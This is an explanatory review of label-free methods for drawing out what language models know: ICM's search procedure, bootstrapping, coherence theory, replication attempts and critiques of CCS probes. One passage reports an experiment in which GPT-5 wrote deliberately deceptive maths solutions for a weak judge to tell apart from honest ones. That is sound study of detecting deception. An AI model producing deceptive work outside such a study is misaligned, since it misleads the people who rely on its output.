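The number of possible labellings doubles with each added claim, so ICM cannot score them all. Instead, it builds up a labelled set through a search based on simulated annealing, a standard technique that early on accepts some changes that lower the score and later accepts fewer.

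1. It picks eight claims at random, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It draws another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a consistency rule with labelled ones get a much higher chance, for example 100 times the usual weight.
3. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds more probable with the current labelled set in the prompt.
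4. It repairs any contradictions that the new label causes.
5. It compares U before and after. If U has risen, the change stays. If U has fallen by an amount d, the change stays with probability exp(−d/T).

It then returns to the second step. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), where n is the number of steps.

The number of claims labelled at the start is a compromise. With none, the model lacks context for the task and does little better than chance. When Wen and colleagues labelled every claim at the start, either randomly or by zero-shot prompting, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

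The acceptance rule favours claims that the model is sure about. When α is 50, a new label with probability 0.9 lowers U by 5.3, unless it also makes other labels easier to predict. The search would keep such a label 59% of the time at the first step and about 3% of the time at step 256. For a label with probability 0.99, the figures are 95% and 72%. Wen and colleagues sometimes had to lower α because a high value, though it usually gives better labels, can make the search reject so many that it makes little progress.

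When two claims have contradictory labels, ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for them and picks the pair with the highest U. It does this before deciding whether to keep the new label, so a correct label that conflicts with earlier mistakes can lead ICM to correct them. A simpler search would reject the new label because of the conflict.

The published pseudocode weakens this step by keeping a repair only if it raises U. Such repairs could never lead from "all True" to the correct labelling in the table, because U would have to fall from −14.3 to −21.1. However, Wen and colleagues report that ICM rarely gives every claim the same label on TruthfulQA, even without the consistency rule. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, it nearly always did so when they removed the rule.

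On sets of 128 items, the search took an average of 2.5 iterations per item on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the model must score every label already in the set at each iteration, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of items. All the labelled items must also fit into one prompt, which rules out long texts.

Wen and colleagues therefore designed a second version for large datasets. The model first labels every example zero-shot. The researchers then split the data into parts, keeping rival answers to the same question together. To relabel each part, they use the model fine-tuned on the labels of all the other parts. Within each group of rival answers, they keep the label with the highest confidence and change the rest to be consistent with it. They then merge the parts and repeat. This version never computes U and has no acceptance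 rule. It promotes mutual predictability only indirectly, by replacing each label with the prediction of a model trained on other labels.

### What ICM scored

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training on gold labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model from OpenAI.

| Source of the labels | TruthfulQA (Llama 3.1 70B) | GSM8K-verification (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | about 60% | 48% |
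| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% |
| Gold | 92.0% | 78.1% |

ICM recovers about 97% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels on TruthfulQA, and about 96% on GSM8K. TruthfulQA scores varied between runs by ±0.6 for ICM and ±1.0 for gold labels, which is about as large as the 1.1-point difference between the two.

The size of the test set adds uncertainty. If the 1,000 TruthfulQA claims were independent and the methods were tested on separate samples, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.25 points. Gold labels could then be anywhere from 1.4 points worse than ICM to 3.6 points better. Testing both methods on the same claims narrows this range, but having several claims about each question widens it. The scores support saying that ICM comes within a few points of gold labels, which is slightly weaker than saying that it matches them.

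The ceiling also comes from a modest amount of training data, so Canavan and colleagues say ICM matches gold labels "for small training sets". More gold labels might raise the ceiling without improving ICM's score.

GPT-4o's labels did nine points worse than ICM's on TruthfulQA but only two points worse on GSM8K. The TruthfulQA gap is surprising, because one would expect a commercial chat model to recognise common misconceptions at least as well as a base model does. One possible explanation is that judging a doubtful claim on its own is less reliable than choosing a label that has to fit hundreds of others. Another is that ICM had help from a consistency rule built on gold labels. If GPT-4o judged each claim separately, it had no such help, and the nine-point gap would overstate the value of coherence. GSM8K is the cleaner comparison, because its consistency rule needs only the final answers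 in the solutions.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on tasks where the labels come from people. On Alpaca, which involves picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM clearly beat training on labels from human annotators. On identifying the blog post written by a man, it matched training on gold labels. ICM also beat zero-shot prompting of the official Llama chat models by a wide margin on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and Alpaca, though as far as Wen and colleagues know, Meta did not train those models directly on these tasks.

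A labelling that followed popular belief would mark many of TruthfulQA's false claims True and could not score close to 90%. The TruthfulQA score therefore shows that, for Llama 3.1 70B with the benchmark's claims in its prompt, labels close to the truth were more predictable than labels that followed popular belief.

An informal replication suggests what that pattern might be. A reader commenting on the post in which Wen and colleagues announced the paper described running the method and asking the model every 100 calls to explain its labels. On TruthfulQA, the model described one group as factually correct, scientifically supported or carefully qualified statements, and the other as myths, misconceptions and oversimplified claims. The first group included the claim that watermelon seeds simply pass through the digestive tract. The model's explanation may not reflect how it chose the labels,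 but it fits a model that was trained on many articles debunking myths and can recognise the styles in which myths and corrections are written, which is a narrower skill than distinguishing true claims from false ones.

### Tests of whether the result is real

Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true", so they looked for ways the gold labels might have leaked into training. They repeated the experiment several times on different datasets, and ran ICM on a new file containing the data without the labels. One of them also reproduced the findings independently with separate code, on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

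These checks make it unlikely that the model trained directly on the gold labels, but they might not detect that the TruthfulQA consistency rule relies on those labels. As Shrivastava and colleagues describe, the data contain identifiers for the combinations of labels that ICM may assign, so a file without the labels could still carry information about them.

Llama might also have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Meta's training data, but they find this less worrying because zero-shot accuracy was close to chance and because they had rewritten both benchmarks as True-or-False tasks. The first argument is weak because the case for ICM assumes that a base model can know an answer and fail to give it when prompted zero-shot, and this would apply to memorised answers too.

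Wen and colleagues also tested whether ICM's labels are good merely because most of them are correct. If a model can learn a task just as well when some of its examples are wrong, any labels of similar accuracy would match gold labels. They made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had its errors in random places, and put each set into many-shot prompts for the Llama models. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

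This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence that coherence adds something beyond accuracy. A random error may label an obviously true claim False and obscure the pattern the examples are meant to show. ICM's errors are more likely to fall on claims where the wrong label looked plausible alongside the other labels, so the pattern survives. But a label can fit the model's understanding of a task and still be wrong, so the experiment cannot show that the understanding is correct.

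ICM starts from eight random labels, so an unlucky start might also ruin it. All eight will be wrong in one start out of 256, so Wen and colleagues might never have encountered this case in their main experiments. They tested the effect on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B by starting from eight correct, eight random or eight wrong labels. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Eight wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately, and Wen and colleagues attribute the partial recovery to the search revisiting and correcting earlier labels.

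Two features of ICM make it less likely that eight wrong labels will lead the search to the exact reverse of the correct labelling, even though reversed labels follow the same pattern. First, the model already associates "True" with true claims, so reversed labels are probably harder for it to predict. Second, the consistency rule forbids marking two rival answers True but allows marking both False. Reversing the correct labels for a maths problem with two different wrong answers would mark both True and break the rule.

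Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentions the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot draw out a concept unless it is already salient to the model, meaning the model readily uses it to sort the examples. The failure also suggests that ICM was not secretly training on the gold labels, because a method that did so should have learned to prefer the poems that mention the sun.

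However, the poem task has no obvious bearing on misconceptions. ICM could not find the intended labels because a preference for poems about the sun is arbitrary. Popular beliefs are a danger for the opposite reason, since the model has learned them well and may predict them more easily than the truth. Testing this requires data with two salient patterns, only one of which is intended.

### Coherence as regularization

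The experiments leave open why labels that fit together should be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that covers ICM, bootstrapping and debate between copies of a model. They define the coherence of a labelling by adding its labels one at a time:

χ(D) = Σₙ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, the labels before it)

If the model's predictions follow the chain rule of probability, this sum is the log probability the model gives the whole labelling, and the order of the labels doesn't matter. ICM's mutual predictability differs only in that each label is predicted from all the others, including later ones. Qiu and colleagues describe it as a two-way variant of coherence.

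The difference between coherence and mutual predictability matters when two labellings are both internally consistent. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the correct labelling of some claims, 0.1 to the opposite labelling, and zero to any mixture of the two. In either labelling, each label is certain once the others are in the prompt, so both have a mutual predictability of zero, the highest possible value. Their coherence differs, at −0.15 for the correct labelling and −3.3 for the opposite one. ICM would score them equally, and its starting labels could determine which one it finds. Qiu and colleagues mention a related dispute in philosophy, where some writers worry that mutually supporting beliefs are justified only circularly.

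Coherence with its sign reversed is also a description length, the number of bits needed to write the labelling down in a code based on the model's predictions. Labels that follow a pattern the model knows take few bits, and arbitrary labels take many. Qiu and colleagues use this length as a form of regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions that stops a learner from fitting its examples too closely. In their setting, the learner has N labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It chooses the labelling with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples after subtracting

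√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where δ is the chance that the resulting guarantee fails. With 1,000 labelled examples and δ at 5%, the penalty is about 15 points for a labelling of 20 bits and about 21 points for one of 40 bits. The longer labelling would have to fit the examples nearly six points better to win.

Qiu and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the code comes from the distribution closest to the one that generated the data. They argue that a pretrained model should supply the code because it has learned from the largest sample of data, which makes it the best available approximation of the data-generating distribution.

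The theorem applies only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the expected description length. If a model gives each label a probability of 0.9, a set of 2,560 labels takes about 389 bits, so δ would have to be far below 2⁻³⁸⁹. The guarantee is therefore about extraordinarily unlucky outcomes and may not describe typical ones. Qiu and colleagues add that the method with the best guaranteed minimum may not perform best in practice, and that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularization.

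The theorem also assumes labelled examples, which ICM does not have. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining already supplies the supervision, so maximising coherence alone should have the same effect as the full procedure if the number of unlabelled examples is right. They give an informal argument for this but no proof. The chain rule also holds only approximately for real language models, because the order of the examples in a prompt can change the predictions.

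For misconceptions, the main objection is that a set of false beliefs can be perfectly coherent. Qiu and colleagues, using the example of conspiracy theories, reply that coherence is applied to a pretrained model, and that most coherent falsehoods score lower because they contradict what the model has learned. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one answer. Their reply works well for falsehoods that are rare in the training data, but less well for the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, which are common there.

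Qiu and colleagues also report some preliminary experiments, though none on common misconceptions. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced maths problems and, on request, deceptive ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then judged them. It assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution separately, but the honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. A weak judge can therefore get useful information from coherence that it misses when it judges solutions separately, at least when the deception is produced on request.

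In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model solved GSM8K problems in 40 rounds, each time with its own earlier solutions to other problems in the prompt. In the best of four settings, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and accuracy on held-out problems rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires labels. Part of the higher average comes from picking the best of many noisy scores, but Qiu and colleagues also saw runs collapse onto coherent answers that were less accurate.

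A second theory defines coherence differently. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) call a model coherent if it gives the same answers to equivalent inputs, such as a question and its paraphrase. They prove that moving a model to the nearest coherent one brings it closer, on average, to an ideal coherent model.

Suppose a model gives a claim a 0.9 probability of being true in one wording and 0.5 in another. The nearest coherent answer, measured by squared distance, is 0.7 for both. If the claim is true, the ideal answer is 1 for both wordings, and the squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18. If the claim is false, the ideal answer is 0, and the error falls from 1.06 to 0.98. In this example, becoming coherent reduces the squared distance to every coherent set of answers by the same 0.08, including a set that contains the misconception. Coherence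 is therefore guaranteed to reduce the model's error here, but that gives no reason to expect the truth over a consistent error.

### Later uses of mutual predictability

Later work has applied ICM to questions about values, where the labels record what people think. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used it on three benchmark datasets to find out whether base models have a capacity for moral reasoning that can be elicited without human labels.

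*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to survey questions to predict how people from a given country or group would answer. For the three groups with the lowest accuracy, the researchers took the four labels with the lowest ICM confidence, asked for the correct answers, held those fixed and reran the search. Accuracy rose substantially, with the largest gain, 33%, for Nigeria, while the coherence of the labels fell. The survey questions do not test truth, but for these groups a less coherent labelling was closer to the real answers than the most coherent one ICM had found.

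Mutual predictability can also be used to choose labels for a linear probe. In the discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, a researcher described searching for the consistent set of labels that a probe predicts best when trained on some examples and tested on the rest. With activations from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 unlabelled training examples, this method closed about 100% of the gap to supervised probes on standard datasets, but it failed on one about news topics. The researcher later added that the results of follow-up experiments on ICM, which they were supervising, had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

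## The case that simpler techniques explain most of the gain

ICM combines several techniques, most of them simpler than searching for the labels that best predict one another. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested these techniques separately on the datasets that Wen and colleagues had used. They concluded that most of the gain comes from bootstrapping, which reuses the model's own predictions as examples, and from removing contradictions. Fabien Roger of Anthropic is an author of both studies.

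### Taking ICM apart

Shrivastava and colleagues list five features of ICM that could explain its accuracy. The search starts from a few random labels, which may clarify the task for the model even if they are wrong. It then labels new claims with earlier predictions in the prompt, so better labels could lead to better predictions. It tends to reject low-confidence labels, so it may settle easy claims before hard ones. It also removes contradictions. The fifth feature is mutual predictability, the score that ICM was designed to maximise. Shrivastava and colleagues built methods from only the first four features.

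The random-label baseline puts a few training examples in the prompt and randomly labels half of them True and the other half False. Labeling each example independently at random gave similar results.

Bootstrapping takes three steps:

1. The model labels a random subset of the training data zero-shot.
2. It labels a second random subset with eight of the first predictions in each prompt, four of them True and four False.
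3. It judges the test claims with 128 of the second-round predictions in the prompt, again half True and half False.

For fine-tuning, the third step uses 32 examples to label more training data, and the researchers then train the model on that data. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points to the prompting results and nothing to the fine-tuning results. Starting from random-label prompts instead of zero-shot predictions made little difference. Taking equal numbers of True and False examples suits these datasets because their training sets are roughly balanced.

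The confident version of bootstrapping labels 512 examples in each round and keeps only the 64 True and 64 False predictions with the highest confidence. This imitates how ICM might work from easy claims to hard ones.

The procedure for removing contradictions depends on the dataset. On GSM8K, the researchers give each solution a truth score, which is positive if the model prefers True to False. If the highest-scoring solution to a problem scores above zero, they mark it True, along with any others that give the same answer, and mark the rest False. Otherwise, they mark every solution False. Suppose three solutions to a problem give the answers 5, 5 and 8, with scores of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. The rule marks the first two True and the third False, whereas judging each solution separately would mark the first and third True.

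This rule can also introduce errors. Two solutions that both end in 5 may have different gold labels, because those labels depend on the working as well as the final number, but the rule always gives them the same label. On Alpaca, each pair of responses appears in two prompts with opposite claims about which is better, and the rule marks the higher-scoring prompt True. On TruthfulQA, Shrivastava and colleagues kept Wen and colleagues' rule, which relies on the gold labels and may inflate accuracy.

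Consistency is enforced only on the training data, because at test time a user may have a single answer to judge and no others to compare it with. The rule would also be unusually powerful on the GSM8K test set, because each problem there has exactly one right and one wrong solution.

Each method can supply labels for a prompt or for iterative fine-tuning. In the latter, the method labels 512 training examples, the model trains on them, and the updated model labels the next 512. After three passes through the training set, the model judges the test claims zero-shot. With random-label prompting, the model trains on the predictions it makes with randomly labelled examples in its prompt, not on the random labels themselves.

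### How much of the gap the simple methods recover

The ranges below cover the different datasets. Prompting and iterative fine-tuning each have their own gold-label ceiling.

| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by iterative fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label examples | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first row shows that more than half of the gain from prompting with gold labels does not depend on the labels being correct. Shrivastava and colleagues used only two random-label examples for these results. With four such examples, accuracy rose by about 13 points over zero-shot prompting on TruthfulQA and about 10 points on GSM8K. On Alpaca, a single random-label example brought accuracy within a point of that from gold-label prompting.

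Since random labels can't indicate which claims are true, most of this gain must come from seeing the task format. Equal numbers of the two labels may also weaken the model's preference for one of the words, a bias that Burns and colleagues had corrected by moving the threshold. Either way, zero-shot accuracy understates what the model can do with a minimal prompt. On TruthfulQA, a few examples in the right format would close part of the large gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels.

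Random labels do not always help. On the task of identifying which blog post a man wrote, they made accuracy significantly worse than zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot accuracy was already about 75%, close to the ceiling of about 78%, so a clearer format could raise it only slightly, and misleading labels could lower it by more. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match the accuracy of gold labels in the prompt.

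GSM8K most clearly shows where correct labels matter. With random labels, accuracy stopped rising at about 61%, with four examples. With gold labels, it kept rising to about 68%, with 16 examples. The four random-label examples added about 10 points, which implies that zero-shot accuracy was about 51%. Random labels therefore produced roughly 10 of the 17 points that gold labels added over zero-shot prompting, or 59%, and the other seven required labels that distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

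Bootstrapping supplied such labels, though it needed at least two rounds to make much difference on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, every round brought accuracy closer to the gold-label result. Keeping only confident predictions helped less than Shrivastava and colleagues had expected. The most confident quarter of zero-shot predictions was much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA but only slightly more accurate on GSM8K and Alpaca. Using only these predictions improved the result of one round of bootstrapping on TruthfulQA, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

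Fine-tuning on zero-shot labels with the contradictions removed did almost as well as fine-tuning on gold labels on GSM8K and Alpaca. It fell short on TruthfulQA, even with a consistency rule built on the gold labels. Format and consistency therefore don't fully explain the TruthfulQA result, and bootstrapping is the simplest candidate for explaining the rest.

However, iterative fine-tuning tests more than consistency, because the updated model labels each new batch, which is a form of bootstrapping. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried labelling the whole training set once and fine-tuning on those fixed labels. With consistent zero-shot labels and a small training set, this did significantly worse than the iterative version. Part of the success on GSM8K and Alpaca therefore comes from the model learning from its own improved predictions.

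A high recovery in one column can go with a modest score. On GSM8K, prompting with gold labels reaches about 68%, but Wen and colleagues report 78.1% for fine-tuning on them. A prompting method could therefore recover its whole gap and still score about ten points below a fine-tuned model.

### Why matching gold labels depends on the amount of data

Both studies set the ceiling with roughly 2,000 to 2,600 gold labels. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about ten points. The simple methods improved less, and in most cases did not improve or collapsed to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

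In Wen and colleagues' results, ICM recovers 29 of the 30 points between zero-shot prompting and gold labels on GSM8K. If the gold-label score rose by ten points and ICM's stayed the same, ICM would recover 29 of 40, or about 72%. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody in either study ran ICM on 30,000 examples. Shrivastava and colleagues say it might also fall behind gold labels at that size. TruthfulQA has only 3,560 claims, which is too few to make the comparison for misconceptions at this scale.

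A label-free method has not necessarily failed at elicitation when a large fine-tuning run scores higher. Shrivastava and colleagues think that large runs teach the model something new, whereas label-free methods can only draw out what it already knows. On that view, fine-tuning on a few thousand labels may fairly measure the model's existing ability, and further gains come from learning. But no sharp boundary separates elicitation from learning at 2,500 examples, so a claim that a label-free method matches gold labels applies only to a particular number of labels.

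The collapse is a separate problem. During iterative fine-tuning, the model's errors become training data for the next round, so a mistaken pattern can reinforce itself. Fixing the labels prevented the collapse, but a large fixed set of consistent labels from random-label prompts or bootstrapping worked no better than a small one. The number of rounds may matter more than the amount of data. If the batches stayed at 512, one pass through 30,000 examples would take about 59 rounds, nearly four times as many as the whole run on 2,560 examples.

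Qiu and colleagues saw a similar instability when a small model repeatedly solved maths problems with its own earlier solutions in the prompt. Some runs collapsed when every new solution depended on the latest set. They reduced the problem by drawing new solutions from an equal mixture of the model prompted with the latest solutions and the model given its original prompt. This suggests that drawing partly on the untrained model could also stabilise iterative fine-tuning, though Shrivastava and colleagues did not report trying it.

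More unlabelled data did help in another experiment by Wen and colleagues. They used the version of ICM for large datasets to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it on the scores. With the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 0.74 after training on 512 pairs of responses to 0.79 after training on 5,000. Training on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels.

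### The prompt, the cost and attempts to repeat ICM

The simple methods can't be compared quite directly with ICM's published scores, because the original prompts had a small fault, a space at the end. Llama models usually treat a word and the space before it as one unit, so in their training text a separate space is more often followed by a number than by a word. For example, the model continued "The capital of France is" with Paris, but when a space was added at the end, it continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain.

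When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space from the prompt, zero-shot accuracy improved slightly and accuracy with random-label examples improved more. The space could have lowered ICM's published scores too, so a simple method that matches them with the corrected prompt might still do worse than ICM with the same correction. The space also makes zero-shot accuracy a slightly less reliable measure of what the base model knows. Differences in prompt format may partly explain why Shrivastava and colleagues found zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on the blog-post task, while Wen and colleagues reported about 65%.

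Shrivastava and colleagues could not correct the comparison by rerunning ICM, because they failed to reproduce its results. With the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On a balanced set of that size, 46% is indistinguishable from guessing. On the blog-post task, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems.

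The rise to 75% shows that the search can find good labels on Alpaca, at least for a while. But stopping it when accuracy peaks would require measuring accuracy against gold labels, which a label-free method doesn't have.

Shrivastava and colleagues report attempts only on Alpaca and the blog posts, so these failures do not directly concern TruthfulQA or GSM8K. There is also some evidence that ICM works outside the original experiments. A co-author of the original paper reproduced its findings with separate code on another model, and *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* reports gains from ICM on survey questions. The reader who ran the method informally on TruthfulQA got a sensible split between facts and myths but gave no accuracy figure. That reader also thought that consistency and the word in the prompt that names the concept, such as "truthfulness", were much larger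 factors. An independent test of ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 70B would be more informative than any of these.

The amount of computation required makes such a test difficult. Because ICM rescores the whole labelled set at every step, labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, even if each example needs only one attempt. That is about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Splitting the 2,560 examples into ten sets of 256 would reduce the total to about 330,000, but ICM could no longer use the labels in one set to judge those in another.

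Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four high-end Nvidia H200 processors. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 items from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. With up to 32 examples, it took a few minutes. Bootstrapping's computation grows in proportion to the number of items because each item needs a fixed number of predictions.

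### Whether bootstrapping maximises coherence indirectly

The simple methods don't calculate mutual predictability, but Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping may still increase it. In each round, the model chooses the label it finds most probable given a sample of earlier labels. Labels chosen this way should usually be easier to predict from one another than the labels they replace. Bootstrapping could then succeed for the same reason Wen and colleagues gave for ICM.

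Qiu and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. They consider a simple form of bootstrapping in which the model produces answers one at a time, with all its previous answers in the prompt. If the model samples each answer in proportion to its probability, and its predictions obey the chain rule, it will produce each complete set of answers in proportion to the probability it assigns to that set. More coherent sets therefore come up more often.

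Qiu and colleagues use a parameter β to describe how simple bootstrapping differs from searching for the most coherent set of labels. The chance of returning a set is proportional to the probability the model gives it, raised to the power β. Simple bootstrapping approximates this rule with β close to 1, and the search corresponds to a very large β. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to the correct set of labels for some claims, 0.3 to a set that follows popular belief and 0.1 to a third set. The correct set is returned 60% of the time at β = 1 and about 94% of the time at β = 4. If the first two probabilities were swapped, β = 4 would return the popular set about 94% of the time.

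The theorem applies only loosely to the procedure of Shrivastava and colleagues, who take the more probable label instead of drawing one at random and include a sample of the previous round's labels in each prompt. Still, the theorem makes a sharp division between bootstrapping and coherence hard to defend. The version of ICM for large datasets makes it harder still, because it replaces the explicit score with repeated relabelling and training, which is almost the same as bootstrapping with consistency and fine-tuning. The main difference is that in each round a separate model relabels each part of the data, after further training on the current labels of the other parts.

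The experiments cast doubt on whether ICM needs its explicit score and its rule for accepting or rejecting labels. Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability "the most important term" in their method, because removing the consistency rule often left the best results unharmed and mainly made runs less reliable. Shrivastava and colleagues rank consistency among the two most useful parts. Both findings can be right, because the techniques may partly substitute for one another. Removing consistency does little harm when the score already favours compatible labels, and adding it helps a lot when there is no such score. Neither study isolated the score's contribution by switching it on and off while keeping bootstrapping, consistency and the prompt fixed.

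The evidence that coherent labels are useful is stronger than the evidence that ICM's search is needed to find them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* compares ICM's labels with less coherent labels whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of theirs. ICM's labels gave better predictions on all four datasets, by about eight points on each of two survey benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, the less coherent labels did no better than zero-shot prompting. Wen and colleagues had found the same pattern when they compared ICM's labels with labels containing randomly placed errors. But in both experiments the less coherent labels were artificially scrambled. Neither experiment included labels from bootstrapping, which are the model's own predictions and so may have errors as coherent as ICM's.

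Shrivastava and colleagues also compared a probe based on mutual predictability with CCS and found they did about equally well. They conclude that closing most of the gap to performance with fewer than 3,000 gold labels on Alpaca or GSM8K is "not a very high bar". They see no strong reason to expect the simple techniques to draw out knowledge beyond human ability, since they may fail where false beliefs are consistent and salient. Wen, the ICM paper's first author, is more optimistic, writing in a forum comment that label-free methods definitely have the potential to work at that level.

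In later work, Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping instead of ICM on harder data, citing its similar label accuracy and much lower compute requirements. Their results apply to ICM only to the extent that the two methods produce the same labels when truth is no longer the most salient feature.

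## The case that label-free methods find the most salient feature

A label-free method can score well on a benchmark because truth is the feature of the data that is most salient, meaning easiest to pick out without labels. If another feature were more salient, the same method might find that instead. On this reading, the good scores since 2022 reflect the datasets as much as the methods. ICM's failure on the poem task, where the intended preference was arbitrary, also fits this reading.

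A supervised probe works if the model represents truth along some direction, but a label-free probe also needs truth to be the most prominent difference within the contrast pairs. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) gives this as the likely reason that unsupervised probes improved more sharply than supervised probes between the first and second halves of a model's layers. The unsupervised probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, jumped from about 0.5 to as much as 0.8.

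### Any yes-or-no property can make the CCS loss zero

CCS trains a probe to give the two halves of a contrast pair confident and opposite probabilities. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google, prove that this requirement does not single out truth. Take any property h of a question that is either 1 or 0, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

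consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

and the probe's answer to the question is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers simply reproduce h.

Suppose each prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative and also gives the opinion of a character called Alice. The text x⁺ ends in "positive" and x⁻ ends in "negative". Let h be 1 when Alice thinks the review is positive. The table compares the resulting probe with a perfect truth probe.

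| Review | Alice's opinion | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Alice probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Positive | Negative | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Negative | Positive | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss in every row, but the Alice probe is right about only half of the reviews. Alice's opinion is the same in both halves of a pair, so the final word agrees with her in exactly one half, just as it is correct in exactly one half. Replacing Alice with "most people" would produce a probe that answers every question with the popular belief.

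A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. Suppose a probe gives the two halves of a pair probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so that its answer is 0.85. Subtracting each probability from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer becomes 0.15. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence loss also stays the same in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use, which treats outputs near 1 as confident as well as outputs near 0. Reversing the outputs on chosen questions can therefore make any probe give any desired set of answers at the same loss.

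The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. With 600 training pairs and several thousand activations per text, even a linear probe restricted to a single direction can usually fit almost any yes-or-no pattern in the training data. But it will predict a pattern on new questions only if the model represents something that corresponds to it. Which of the model's features the probe finds then depends on the data, the prompt and the training procedure, which the argument from negation does not address.

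Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss steers CCS towards high-variance directions. On film reviews, probes trained with that loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. CCS therefore favours such directions whether or not they represent truth.

When several features in the data reverse within pairs, the result can also depend on the random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem found an average accuracy of 71% at the answer word, with a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 starts. They attribute such unreliable results to datasets that don't isolate a single feature.

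### What the probes found when the prompt contained a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues added a distraction to prompts to test which features label-free probes find. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one already trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS, the PCA probe and k-means, which sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, using probes with random weights as the floor and logistic regression as the ceiling. On Chinchilla's unmodified prompts, PCA and k-means did at least as well as CCS overall, which is further evidence that the paired data matter more than the CCS loss.

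The simplest test added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods at judging the reviews fell from a high level to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

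*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how this result can occur even though both halves of a pair end in the same added word, which should cancel out when the probe compares them. A model may represent the combination of two features along a separate direction. Suppose one direction has the value 1 for texts that end in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The "positive" and "negative" texts then each average zero, so subtracting each group's average changes nothing. The difference within each pair is 2 for banana and −2 for shed, which is the pattern CCS and PCA look for.

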